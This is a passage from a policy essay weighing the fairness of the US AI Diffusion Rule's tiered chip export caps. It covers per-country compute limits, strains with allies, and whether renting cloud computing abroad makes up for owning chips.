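In May 2025 the Carnegie Endowment proposed keeping some version of the tiers but treating India, Israel and Poland more favorably. On this evidence, that was a reasonable compromise. It would have given fewer friendly countries a reason to turn to Chinese suppliers while still limiting chip sales to places with known smuggling routes, although India is now one of those places.

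### May one country ration computing power for most others?

The caps could have been unfair even if no buyer had turned to Huawei. Countries commonly refuse to export dangerous technology, and few people think they must sell it to everyone who can pay. The Diffusion Rule went further because it covered chips made in Taiwan and sold by one foreign company to another. More than a hundred countries would have faced a limit on their computing power that they had no part in setting.

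Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, most countries agreed not to build nuclear weapons, and in return the treaty recognized their right to peaceful nuclear technology. By contrast, countries in Tier 2 had not agreed to anything, and BIS offered them no procedure for reaching Tier 1. Negotiating a treaty takes years, and BIS expected the frontier of AI to move a full generation in about 12 months. That is a good reason to act first and negotiate afterward, but it does not explain why the rule gave countries no way to move up.

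Giving every country the same cap was the hardest part to defend. Malta would have had one H100-equivalent for every 11 residents, and India one for every 29,000. BIS was concerned about the size of clusters, which does not depend on population, but it could have limited each cluster's size and still allowed India more clusters.

Most poorer countries would not have come near their caps. Cassava Technologies, one of the companies behind Egypt's Nvidia data center, announced plans in 2025 for about 12,000 Nvidia chips across Egypt, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria. Together, the four countries' caps would have allowed 200,000. Money and electricity limit AI in these countries far more than the Diffusion Rule would have. The rule would have affected small buyers mainly through paperwork and by excluding local dealers from License Exception LPP.

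The rule hurt relations with allies even though it was never enforced. When it was announced in January 2025, it treated Poland and Portugal as less trusted than Germany and Spain, and the European Commission objected the same day. BIS relies on allied governments to help trace chips after export, so offending them also weakened the export controls.

Defenders replied that people in capped countries could still use American computing power through the cloud, which is a strong answer for most users. A Kenyan start-up could have rented H100s in Germany or used a frontier model through an app, and BIS restricted neither unless the start-up wanted to train a model with 10^26 operations or more. Either option might also have cost less than buying its own chips.

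Renting computing power abroad works less well for a hospital or ministry whose data must by law stay in the country, and it brings the country few of the jobs and skills that come with running a data center. It also leaves the customer dependent on decisions made abroad. In July 2025, Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union, but not India, imposed sanctions on it. Microsoft restored the services within days, after Nayara went to court. A government that worries about such a cutoff wants some computing power of its own, so a cap on chips matters to it even when cloud access is cheap and plentiful.
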